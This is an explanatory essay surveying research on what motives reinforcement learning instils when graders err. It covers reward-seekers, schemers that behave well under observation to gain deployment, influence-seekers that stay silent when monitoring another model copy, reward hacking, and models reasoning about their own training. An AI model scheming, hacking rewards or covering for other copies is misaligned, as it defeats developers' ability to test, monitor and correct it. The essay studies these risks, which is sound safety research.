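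Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the essay in a review, later clarified that Turner was right that it is not true by definition that trained models will optimize reward. But Järviniemi thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and is unsure how strategic they will become. This seems the most reasonable reading of the exchange. Turner refutes the claim that training on reward must produce a model that wants reward, but not the claim that it often could.

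### Different motives that score equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these possibilities. It describes a model's decisions as the result of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the model that influence what it does. A pattern is *fit* if the behavior it causes leads training and developers to give it more influence over the deployed model. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions the model believes will bring about some result. A motivation in this sense need not resemble human desire.

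Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. They judge a pattern by tracing its consequences. The pattern causes actions, which affect how many tests pass and the score, and therefore the reward. Reward then strengthens the patterns that caused the actions, which gives them more influence in the deployed model.

Training can strengthen a motivation even if achieving its goal has no effect on the reward used in training. Suppose a model wants the log files to record a high reward. If the best way to achieve this is to pass the tests, the real reward rises too, and training strengthens the motivation. If the model can edit the logs without affecting the real reward, the edit doesn't lead training to strengthen the motivation. Whether training favors this motivation therefore depends on what the model knows and can do.

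Mallen and Shlegeris find that three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit in this example:

- *Reward-seekers* want the reward itself, or something very close to it in the chain.
- *Schemers* want something that depends on having influence after training, such as long-term power, and seek reward in order to keep that influence.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing a particular reward model, that together earn the maximum reward.

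In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, all three could earn full marks. The kludge could do so by combining a drive to answer correctly with habits that match the grader's 30 mistakes.

A model that does what its developers intend would score 970 here, so it would not be maximally fit, but training could still produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable models will fall short of the highest-scoring behavior, partly because in training they never try some of the hacks that would be rewarded. Training might also produce a mostly well-intentioned model with a few bad habits that earn reward where the grader is wrong. Developers can make the intended model more likely by correcting the rewards, or by changing the instructions so that they ask for the rewarded behavior, as in inoculation prompting.

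Training could also change a model's beliefs without changing its motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a model that wants to help its developers and loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. An update might make it want to pass tests by any means, or it might make it believe that the developers want hard-coded answers. Either change would lead it to write the same program. If the developers later convinced the model that they wanted a real solution, only the model with the mistaken belief would reliably change its behavior.

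Developers select models by reward, but also by testing them, reading their reasoning and deciding whether to release them. These checks can expose a reward-seeker, for example if developers honestly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. But they may also favor schemers, which want to be deployed and so have a reason to behave well when developers are watching. If developers could reliably examine a model's internal computation, they could select between patterns that produce the same behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that current methods for examining it would stay reliable under much training pressure.

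The behavioral selection model is much less useful if early events in training have lasting effects. An AI might be penalized a few times for a crude hack, then never try a subtler version that would have earned more. Its final motives would depend on that history as well as on which behavior scores best. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen said the behavioral selection model also omits a system's own reflection and deliberation about its aims, which may turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also expects systems that share memories and communicate to develop motives through something like cultural change, much as human motives depend on culture as well as natural selection. These omissions matter more for future systems that can revise their aims over long periods than for a summarizer during training.

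### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

Reward is only one of the things a model could pursue in order to score well. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses the term *fitness-seeker* for any model that wants influence over its deployed behavior, or something that leads closely to it, for its own sake. The classic reward-seeker wants a high total reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. But policy-gradient methods often strengthen each action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

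G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a model can have either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 at the next step. The second option gives the larger total for the episode, but the first has the larger return, 1 compared with 0.75. A model that wants the highest return for its current action will therefore choose differently from one that wants the highest total. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, Mallen expects the two to behave identically.

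An *influence-seeker* wants to affect how the deployed model behaves, and will give up reward to do so. In the honest tests described above, a reward-seeker should take the reward even if it understands that developers may then retrain it, while an influence-seeker has a reason to refuse. Such a test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against the test could teach a reward-seeker to distrust the test, or replace the reward-seeker with an influence-seeker that is harder to detect.

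The difference could also matter when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A model that wants reward for its own episode will probably report the other copy's misbehavior, because it expects a reward for doing so and gains nothing from staying quiet. An influence-seeker with the same knowledge of its graders might stay quiet, because a report could lead developers to withdraw the model altogether.

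Mallen thinks these alternatives are plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking. Each is a fairly simple goal that could produce high scores across many kinds of training, without the extra reasoning a schemer needs to connect reward to a distant aim. He is not certain of any of them, and he expects real models to have less clear-cut motives than these idealized cases.

Selection on behavior can therefore rule out some motives and still leave several possible. With enough training, it tends to remove motives that regularly lose reward, including honest ones if the grader keeps making the same mistakes. Which of the remaining motives the model ends up with depends on where it started, which computations were active when it was rewarded, and whether training tends to favor one equally rewarded policy over another.

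## Inductive bias between equally rewarded policies

The objection's fourth assumption is that reward determines which policy training produces and how that policy behaves later. When two policies earn the same reward, something else must lead training to one rather than the other. Researchers call this *inductive bias*. It depends on the network's design, the training algorithm and what the model already represents. What the model already represents may include knowledge of its graders, so that knowledge could affect the outcome even where it doesn't affect reward.

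### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, the video game introduced earlier. In each level, an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

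An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59% of levels. A program that just cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The gap may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues think inductive bias mostly determines which goal an agent learns. They expect an agent to learn a substitute goal if it uses simpler features than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Reward could not have taught it to follow color instead of shape, because every target in training was both yellow and a line.

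When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents became much better at fetching it. If an agent that ignores the coin gets it about 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of those levels, or about 0.9% of all levels. A difference in reward of less than 1% therefore overcame much of the bias. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The bias was harder to overcome in a maze where the agent was trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

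In CoinRun, agents learned the intended goal from the exceptions, whereas disagreement cases push training toward the grader-pleasing policy. The CoinRun result suggests that disagreement cases can have a large effect even if they are uncommon. But 2% of a large set of levels is still many levels, and the agents could learn from all of them without knowing anything about how the game awarded points.

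### What correct labels can teach

A model can also learn to rely on irrelevant features when every label is correct. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They analyze a simple policy that scores an answer by adding up weighted features, only some of which matter to its quality.

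With one feature of each kind, let q be the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, and let s be the difference in the irrelevant feature. If training has not moved the model far from its starting point, their equations give these weights, apart from a shared positive factor:

weight on quality = E[s²] × E[q] − E[qs] × E[s]

weight on the irrelevant feature = E[q²] × E[s] − E[qs] × E[q]

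where E is the average over training pairs. Suppose the irrelevant feature is length, and the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Counting "longer" as +1 and "shorter" as −1, E[s] is 0.6. Suppose also that quality differs by 0.5 in half the pairs and by 1.5 in the other half, regardless of length. Then E[q] is 1, E[q²] is 1.25 and E[qs] is 0.6, so the weight on quality is 0.64 and the weight on length is 0.15. The model will now choose the longer of two answers even if its quality is 0.2 lower, although no label ever rewarded length over quality.

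More data of the same kind does not help, because training would reach these weights even with unlimited data. The reliance on length causes mistakes only when length and quality are no longer correlated.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model. Their summary of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, identifies it as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model chose between two hotels at a time. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs similar to those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed.

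Their remedy is *tie training*, which adds pairs of nearly equal quality that differ strongly in the irrelevant details and labels them at random. With these pairs included, accuracy stayed at 92% in the original setting and rose to 83% and 87% in the other two.

If a model represents how much its grader will approve of an answer, that predicted approval will correlate with quality in nearly every training pair, so training might give it some weight. If approval and quality matched exactly, many combinations of weights on the two features would fit a linear model's training data equally well. Gradient descent that started with both weights at zero would then split the weight equally between them, provided the features had the same scale. A model that doesn't represent approval couldn't give it any weight, so knowledge of the grader would affect what training selects even if approval and quality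 never disagreed.

This goes beyond what Moya and colleagues tested, since none of their features concerned a grader. Tie training would also be harder to apply to approval. Developers would need pairs of equally accurate answers where a rater would prefer one, and someone would have to judge their accuracy without making the rater's mistakes.

### Reusing knowledge of the grader

The main reply to the objection is that a model that knows about its grader has less to learn before it can follow the grader-pleasing policy. That policy requires a representation of the grader, much as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator requires a model of a person. A model that already has this representation can reuse it, while one that lacks it would have to build it during training. If training tends to find policies that require less new learning, the same rewards could lead the two models to different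 policies.

*Description length*, the number of bits needed to write a policy down, gives a rough measure of this cost. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 100 are wrong, and reproduces them all. One way is to follow the truth and keep a list of exceptions. The list has to single out one set of 100 labels from all the possible sets of that size, which takes

log₂ [10,000! / (100! × 9,900!)] ≈ 803 bits

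With only 10 errors, the list takes about 111 bits. The other way is to predict the grader's verdict on every input. Suppose this takes 2,000 bits more than following the truth if the model has to work out its grader from scratch, but only 50 more if it already has the knowledge:

| Wrong labels | Truth plus a list | Grader model from scratch | Grader model reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 803 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |
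| 10 | 111 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |

At both error rates, the list is simpler for a model without prior knowledge of the grader, while predicting the grader is simpler for a model that has it, even though both ways of fitting the labels earn full reward. With these figures, prior knowledge makes this difference for any number of errors from 5 to about 310. With fewer errors, the list is simpler even for a model that knows the grader. With more, predicting the grader is simpler even for a model that has to work it out from scratch.

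The result depends on the figures of 2,000 and 50 bits, which are invented, and on the errors having a pattern that a model can predict from knowledge of its grader. If the errors are random, a model with this knowledge still needs the full list of them. If it can predict 90 of the 100 errors, it needs 50 bits plus about 111 for the other ten, which is still much less than the 803 bits for the full list.

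Pleasing the grader by habit can take fewer bits than either option in the table. If all 100 errors come from a rater's trust in abstracts, the rule "repeat the abstract" might take 30 bits. If the errors come from ten unrelated weaknesses, ten such rules would take 300 bits, while a single model of the rater that predicts all the errors might take 50. Reuse should therefore matter most when a grader makes many kinds of mistakes that someone who understood the grader could predict.

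If the grader makes no errors, this calculation favors a policy that aims at the grader's verdict only if the verdict is simpler to represent than the truth. The verdict can be simpler. For example, whether a program passes a visible set of tests is simpler to represent than whether it does everything its user needs. The calculation also compares complete policies, whereas gradient descent can combine parts of several, as when it divides the weight between approval and quality.

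A truthful policy with no list is shorter than any policy that reproduces the errors, but it loses the reward for reproducing them. Training may still produce this policy if the errors are too rare to have much influence before training ends.

### How much simplicity matters

The description-length argument depends on training actually favoring simple policies. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this preference while asking how likely training is to produce schemers, which seek reward to gain power later. The report compares schemers with models that have other motives, but several of its arguments also apply to the choice between grader-pleasing and truthful policies.

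Carlsmith's main reason to expect a preference for simplicity is that a policy using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which can raise reward. Some experimental evidence also suggests that networks with random parameters are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, so the preference may exist before training starts. Carlsmith had not examined that evidence in depth, and warns that "simplicity" can mean several things, such as the length of an equivalent computer program or the number of parameters a network uses.

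Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward, so a simpler goal would save less than that. It could save only on the extra parameters needed to make the model aim at a concept it already has. If the model could choose among 2⁵⁰ concepts, it could label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one 20-billionth of the model.

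This estimate supports one part of the reuse argument, because it implies that using an existing representation of the grader adds very little complexity. But a capable model also represents what is true about medicine or programming, often in more detail than it represents any rater, and it can reuse that too. Grader knowledge may therefore remove an obstacle to the grader-pleasing policy without making that policy simpler than honesty.

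The estimate also raises a problem for the whole calculation. If 50 parameters are too few to matter, 803 bits probably are too, since at one parameter per bit they would take up less than a billionth of the model. In a very large network, the reward lost on the grader's mistakes and how easily training can find a way to earn it may matter much more than description length. The reuse argument then has to rely on gradient descent's small steps, which make it easier to connect an existing representation to the model's answers than to build new machinery.

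### The cost of extra steps

Predicting a grader's reaction also takes computation. A truthful model only has to work out the answer, while a model that reasons about its grader may also have to work out whether the grader would recognize that answer and whether another would score higher. If this extra reasoning uses time that the model needs for the task, its reward falls in agreement cases as well.

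Carlsmith makes a similar argument about schemers, which have to work out why good behavior in training serves their long-term aims. In a network that can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps of such reasoning would use 0.1% of them. Carlsmith compares this with the largest possible saving from a simpler goal, a millionth of the parameters, and concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of simplicity. The calculation is deliberately rough. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it again.

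Deception also takes extra work, because someone telling a false story has to invent details and keep them consistent when follow-up questions come, while someone telling the truth can consult the facts. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make such work harder by giving models less time, or by making them plan in writing that people can read.

For graders, though, either honesty or reasoning about the grader can be faster. The medical summarizer can learn what its rater believes from a one-page abstract, but may need to read the whole paper to learn the truth. Looking for what the rater will accept is faster here, and a tighter time limit would favor it more. Even where speed favors honesty over reasoning about the grader, it may favor habit over both. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that speed could favor mixtures of narrow drives over models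 that pursue reward directly, because a specific habit needs less reasoning. It also suggests that a general drive might need fewer parameters than a large collection of habits. Simplicity and speed could therefore favor different policies, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Whether to count the possibilities

Another argument starts from the number of policies or goals that fit the training data. Its general form, given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), is that a process drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys is much more likely to draw an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

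In Carlsmith's version, a model that scores well because it values the task needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, from paperclips to happiness, and still score well in order to gain influence later, so many more goals are compatible with being a high-scoring schemer. This depends on what the model knows, although Carlsmith does not emphasize the point. A model that wanted paperclips would have no reason to write accurate medical summaries if it knew nothing about its training, but it would have one if it understood how developers score and select models. Knowledge of the graders therefore allows many more goals to produce high-scoring behavior.

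Carlsmith gives little weight to the strict form of this argument, which treats every possible model as equally likely. A man who prefers Mexican food may still go to a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Even if schemers outnumbered other models by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, 100 steps of training would be enough to overcome the difference if each step could halve the possibilities. Carlsmith relies instead on the looser argument that because there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, the possibility deserves serious weight until someone gives a good reason to rule it out.

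In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both forms. They point out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will memorize their training data and fail on everything else. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of ways to assign a sum to each has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the assignments that are right on the 992 training problems are wrong on most of the others, yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

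Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. These networks did no better than chance on new data, although many were close, in their parameter values, to a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even though they are available. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument gives no reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith estimates about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods.

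Commenters on the essay replied that a sensible count has to give more weight to simpler possibilities. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a weighted count predicts that networks will generalize. The addition example supports this reply, because the ordinary rule for addition is far shorter than a policy that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and gives a constant answer everywhere else. That policy has to record which problems were in the training set, which alone takes about 18,000 bits.

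Another commenter asked what counting adds once policies are weighted by simplicity. A person who has seen 600 heads in 1,000 flips can be confident that the coin's bias is close to 0.6, even though most guesses about the bias are wrong. The same commenter cited the CoinRun agents, which learned to fetch coins when 2% of the coins in training lay in random places, although countless strange policies would also fit that training set. A supporter of counting answered that those agents could not scheme. A model that can scheme could score well with almost any goal, so good performance in training would be little evidence of which goal it has.

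Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count predicts very little, and their addition example is strong evidence of a bias toward general rules. But this bias does not clearly favor truth over approval, because "give the answer the grader will accept" is also a general rule, and a model that follows it on new inputs is not overfitting. Counting does little to predict whether training selects the truthful policy or the grader-pleasing one, because each is a single policy.

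### What pretraining and instructions favor

Pretraining gives a model many human concepts before any grader scores it. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that concepts a model learns this early, such as honesty and helpfulness, are more likely to shape its motives. Evolution could not give people motives aimed directly at spreading their genes, because they had no such concept until recently. A language model understands what "honest" means before reinforcement learning starts, so training can build on that understanding. Carlsmith still accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, and expects the motives of current models to be strange in important ways.

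Developers also describe how they intend a model to behave in a document called a *model spec*. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that this document could make the intended motives stand out. Together with the human behavior that models learn to imitate in pretraining, it could make those motives easy for training to instill before reward has distinguished them from others.

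A model's knowledge of its training won't necessarily make it less honest. A model can learn from the same document that its developers value truth and what their graders are supposed to reward, and it could use that information to be honest or to please the graders. But pretraining text also contains many accounts of AI systems that pursue reward, and of students who write what their teachers want to hear. The effect of this material on a particular model depends on which ideas its rewarded answers draw on, so researchers have to measure it experimentally.

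### Students with weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the closest early experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They finetuned a large model on labels from a much smaller one, which made many mistakes. The larger model could either copy its supervisor, errors included, or infer the intended task from the labels and do it properly.

The students did some of both. They consistently did better than their supervisors, but worse than the same models trained on correct labels. When the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. For example, if the supervisor scored 60% and GPT-4 could score 90% with correct labels, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%. The students did much worse when they learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

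Burns and colleagues also changed the bias by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these differed from the labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 then recovered nearly 80% of the gap, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The labels stayed the same, so they alone did not determine what the student learned.

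These results show that the student tended toward the truth. They are weaker evidence about a model that knows its grader, because GPT-4 probably learned little in pretraining about how a small model makes mistakes. It resembles the model in the description-length example that has to learn about its grader from scratch. Burns and colleagues recognized this difference and warned that future models will probably represent human behavior well enough to make human errors easier to copy. A better test would use the same student and labels, and vary only how much the student knows about its supervisor's mistakes.

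### Rewarding good behavior directly

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study, gives newer evidence about what a large model learns from its rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested 15 *beneficial traits*, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

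The model trained on the new conversations did better than the other model on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were significant. The model also did at least as well as the other on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

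In a narrower version, which is more relevant to inductive bias, the researchers limited the added 5% to conversations about health, then tested the model on other subjects. Being honest only about health and being honest in general earn the same reward on such conversations, so the reward did not determine which one the model learned. Training favored the broader habit. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, and its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass.

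The improvement depended on the reward, not just the subject matter. In a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded the model for being generally helpful and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

The trait-trained model refused more often, but this does not explain its better results. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

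A grader-pleasing policy could also explain part of this pattern. A model might learn that graders reward careful, honest-sounding answers, then give such answers whenever it suspects a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked 16 tests built from real users' data, which should be harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 percentage points, well below the 9.1 for the full set. These tests also covered different behavior, so the smaller gain does not prove that the model was responding to signs of a test. The researchers accept that the model's awareness of being tested may have contributed.

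A simple habit of chasing scores has a harder time explaining the drop in reward hacking, since hacking was the only way to pass those tasks. But a model aiming only for a good evaluation would also decline to hack if it understood the test's purpose. In the health-only experiment, "be honest" and "give graders the honesty they reward" could earn the same scores in training and in most of the later tests.

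## Whether varied training tasks favor reasoning about the grader

In the health-only experiment, a habit that a model learned on one subject spread to others. The habit of asking what a grader will check could spread in the same way. It might help with medical summaries, computer programs and replies to customers, whereas a habit of trusting abstracts helps only with medical papers. The objection's formula, lead = e × d, does not account for this difference because it adds up rewards one question at a time, as though learning on one question never affected another.

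Suppose a model makes ten training attempts at each of 100 kinds of task. It can practice a skill that works on only one kind in just ten attempts, but it can practice a habit that works on every kind, as reasoning about the grader might, in all 1,000. Training on the whole mixture might therefore favor reasoning about the grader even if training on any single task would favor a skill specific to that task.

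The argument requires each success to strengthen the habit in general, not just on the task where it occurred. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason to expect this. It describes motivations as high-level features inside a network, between its input and the features that select particular words. Some of these features stay the same from task to task, and training may reinforce them along with the outputs they help produce.

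### A model with two routes to reward

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns the argument into a mathematical toy model of when training should produce explicit reasoning about reward. A model can score well without such reasoning. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task.

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types. Either the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, or it doesn't. Three numbers describe the model on each task:

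- p is the share of attempts in which it reasons about reward.
- S is the average reward of those attempts.
- L is the average reward of the other attempts, which rely on local skill.

The expected reward on the task is then

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

The difference S − L is the *skill gap*. If rewards are 0 or 1, S and L are success rates. All three numbers change during training, and the post represents each by its log-odds, which can take any value while the number itself stays between 0 and 1. If training moves each log-odds in proportion to its effect on R, the changes are

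change in log-odds of p = p(1 − p) × (S − L)

change in log-odds of S = k₁ × p × S(1 − S)

change in log-odds of L = k₂ × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

In the first line, reasoning about reward becomes more common when it succeeds more often than local skill, and less common when it succeeds less often. In the other two lines, each route improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants k₁ and k₂, the routes' *learnabilities*, set how quickly each improves with use. Both routes can eventually reach a perfect score.

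These equations quantify selection by consequences and the likelihood of each pattern before selection, the two components of the model in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. One commenter on the toy model saw learnability as a real addition to that earlier model. Thinking about reward might be ineffective at first but improve quickly because it leads a model to try better strategies. However, the commenter thought it quite plausible that narrower drives would make the best strategies easier to find.

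### Training on one task

The interesting case starts with reasoning about reward being rare. While p is small, the first equation has a convenient consequence, which is that 1/p falls by the skill gap at each step:

1/p now ≈ 1/p at the start − sum of the skill gaps so far

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, while local skill succeeds in 20% of the rest. These figures are invented, with a deliberately large gap. With k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1, the gaps add up to about 3.9 before local skill catches up, so 1/p falls from 100 to about 96. The share of attempts that reason about reward therefore rises only from 1% to about 1.04%. After that, local skill is ahead and the share starts to fall.

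Reasoning about reward fails here despite succeeding four times as often at the start, because 99% of the attempts give the model practice at the local skill. *Physics of RL* identifies two ways reasoning about reward can become dominant on a single task. It can start with a large advantage on a task where local skill improves slowly, or it can start with no advantage but improve so fast that it soon gets ahead. If local skill improved only a thirtieth as fast in the example, the gaps would add up to about 117 before local skill caught up, enough for reasoning about reward to dominate.

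### Training on many tasks

With several tasks, what the model learns on one can affect the others. *Physics of RL* allows for three kinds of transfer: in the tendency to reason about reward, in skill at doing so, and in local skill. It first considers N tasks that are all alike. If each of the other tasks contributes a fraction c of what a task contributes to itself, the change in the tendency is multiplied by

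M = 1 + (N − 1) × c

Skill at each route has its own multiplier, with its own value of c, so the many-task case uses the same equations as the one-task case with different learning rates. More tasks favor reasoning about reward if it starts with an advantage and the tendency to do it transfers better than local skill does. Even without an initial advantage, more tasks favor reasoning about reward if skill at it transfers very well.

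Suppose c is 0.5 for the tendency to reason about reward and zero for both kinds of skill. M now multiplies the sum of the gaps, 3.9. For 1/p to fall all the way from 100, M must be about 26, which requires about 50 tasks. With more tasks than that, reasoning about reward becomes common enough to get most of the practice, and it takes over. With fewer, local skill catches up first.

If the model starts out reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, 1/p starts at 1,000 and the model needs about 510 tasks. Training on about ten times as many tasks can therefore offset the reasoning being ten times rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of tasks the *critical diversity*. It forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting rate, with both on logarithmic scales.

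The post also simulates tasks that differ from one another. Each task gets a position in an abstract space, and learning transfers more between nearby tasks than between distant ones. Starting rates, initial skills and learnabilities vary at random. The simulations use up to 10,000 tasks, arranged in three ways, one of them in 100 dimensions. All three arrangements produce nearly the same relation between the starting rate and the critical diversity. The actual number of tasks means little, because the author rescaled the distances to keep that number manageable.

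The simulations make it more plausible that the result can hold when the tasks differ. They are not evidence about language models, because the author chose both the equations and the parameter ranges.

### Where knowledge of the grader enters

*Physics of RL* has no separate quantity for what a model knows about its grader, but that knowledge could affect two of its starting values. A model that has read about graders is more likely to think about them, which raises p. If what it knows is accurate, its reasoning about them should also succeed more often, which raises S. With the same invented figures as before, the number of tasks needed is very sensitive to both:

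| Starting rate of reasoning about reward | Initial success rate of that reasoning | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | about 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 80% | about 510 |
| 1% | 50% | about 180 |
| 1% | 80% | about 50 |

If a developer trained on 200 tasks, reasoning about reward would take over in a model with either of the last two sets of starting values, but not in a model with either of the first two. The grader and the rewards would be the same in each case. This could happen even if the grader made no mistakes, since S and L could be success rates on tasks that it always grades correctly.

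This is a more serious challenge to the objection than a head start on a single task. The objection assumes that both policies succeed equally often in agreement cases and that training is equally likely to find either. When both assumptions fail, the number of tasks can turn a small difference in starting values into a completely different outcome. If the two policies always succeeded equally often, the skill gap would stay at zero and variety would not favor reasoning about reward. If that reasoning did worse than local skill because the model misunderstood its graders, variety would help training remove it.

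The argument implies, contrary to the objection, that developers might gain something by limiting what models know. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of particular training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam expects this to make *metagaming*, or reasoning about how one is graded and overseen, less useful to a model. Some models already know a lot about training. Cam cites a report that GLM-5.3 spontaneously reasoned about how its actions in training could affect its later behavior, and another that Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a group-relative training method reinforces different behaviors. Cam acknowledges that the proposal relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and Geodesic has started experiments to test it.

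*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the toy model to separate two versions of this proposal. Removing knowledge of specific environments would probably lower both p and S, because the model would be less likely to recognize an opportunity to raise its score and would know less about how to use it. Puria would probably support this version. Removing general knowledge about graders is riskier, because models also use it to distinguish kinds of graders.

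Puria gives the example of a model that follows automatic graders to the letter but pays more attention to intent when it works with people. If the model knew less about automatic graders, training might still reward the literal behavior, but the model might no longer associate it with those graders. The behavior could then spread to its work with people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but the example suggests that grader knowledge can affect both the starting values and how much behavior transfers. Knowing graders well could make a model more likely to exploit them but also help confine that behavior to the tasks they grade.

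### What the result depends on

*Physics of RL* calls several of the toy model's assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that an attempt either reasons about reward or doesn't. Another is that transfers from different tasks simply add up. The toy model also trains on every task at once, while real training often moves from easier tasks to harder ones. *Physics of RL* reports experimenting with such a sequence, and the main conclusions seemed unchanged.

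The toy model also has no penalty for reasoning about reward, although some developers penalize long answers. A commenter asked for a penalty and pointed out that it could either favor or discourage this reasoning. If reasoning about reward works on every task, learning it once could be easier than learning a separate skill for each. But if it helps only when the model already has the local skill, training might do better to improve that skill directly. In the earlier example, the simplest penalty, 0.1 points off every attempt that reasons about reward, raises the number of tasks needed from about 50 to about 70. A penalty as large as the initial gap would prevent the reasoning from spreading at all.

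The toy model also treats the two routes as unconnected, so getting better at reading medical papers doesn't help a model reason about its rater. This assumption puts reasoning about reward at a disadvantage, because someone who knows more medicine will also find it easier to write what a medical rater wants. The author suggests a better version in which local skill also helps attempts that reason about reward, but not the other way round. Reasoning about reward takes over more easily in that version, because more practice alone no longer lets local skill catch up.

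The result depends more on how far local skill transfers. The example assumed no transfer. Suppose instead that c for local skill is 0.05, a tenth of its value for the tendency to reason about reward. Adding tasks then also makes local skill improve faster, so the advantage from variety can never exceed a factor of ten, and the example needs a factor of about 26. The share of attempts that reason about reward would peak at about 1.6%, however many tasks the developers added.

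Many useful skills transfer across tasks. One commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is presumably true of careful reading, checking one's work and working out what a user wants. Calling these "local skills" therefore assumes part of the conclusion. *Physics of RL* says that reasoning about reward becomes more common with variety if it gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than direct skills. But in the version with identical tasks, if all three kinds of transfer are equal, adding tasks speeds up every part of training by the same factor and doesn't change which route wins.

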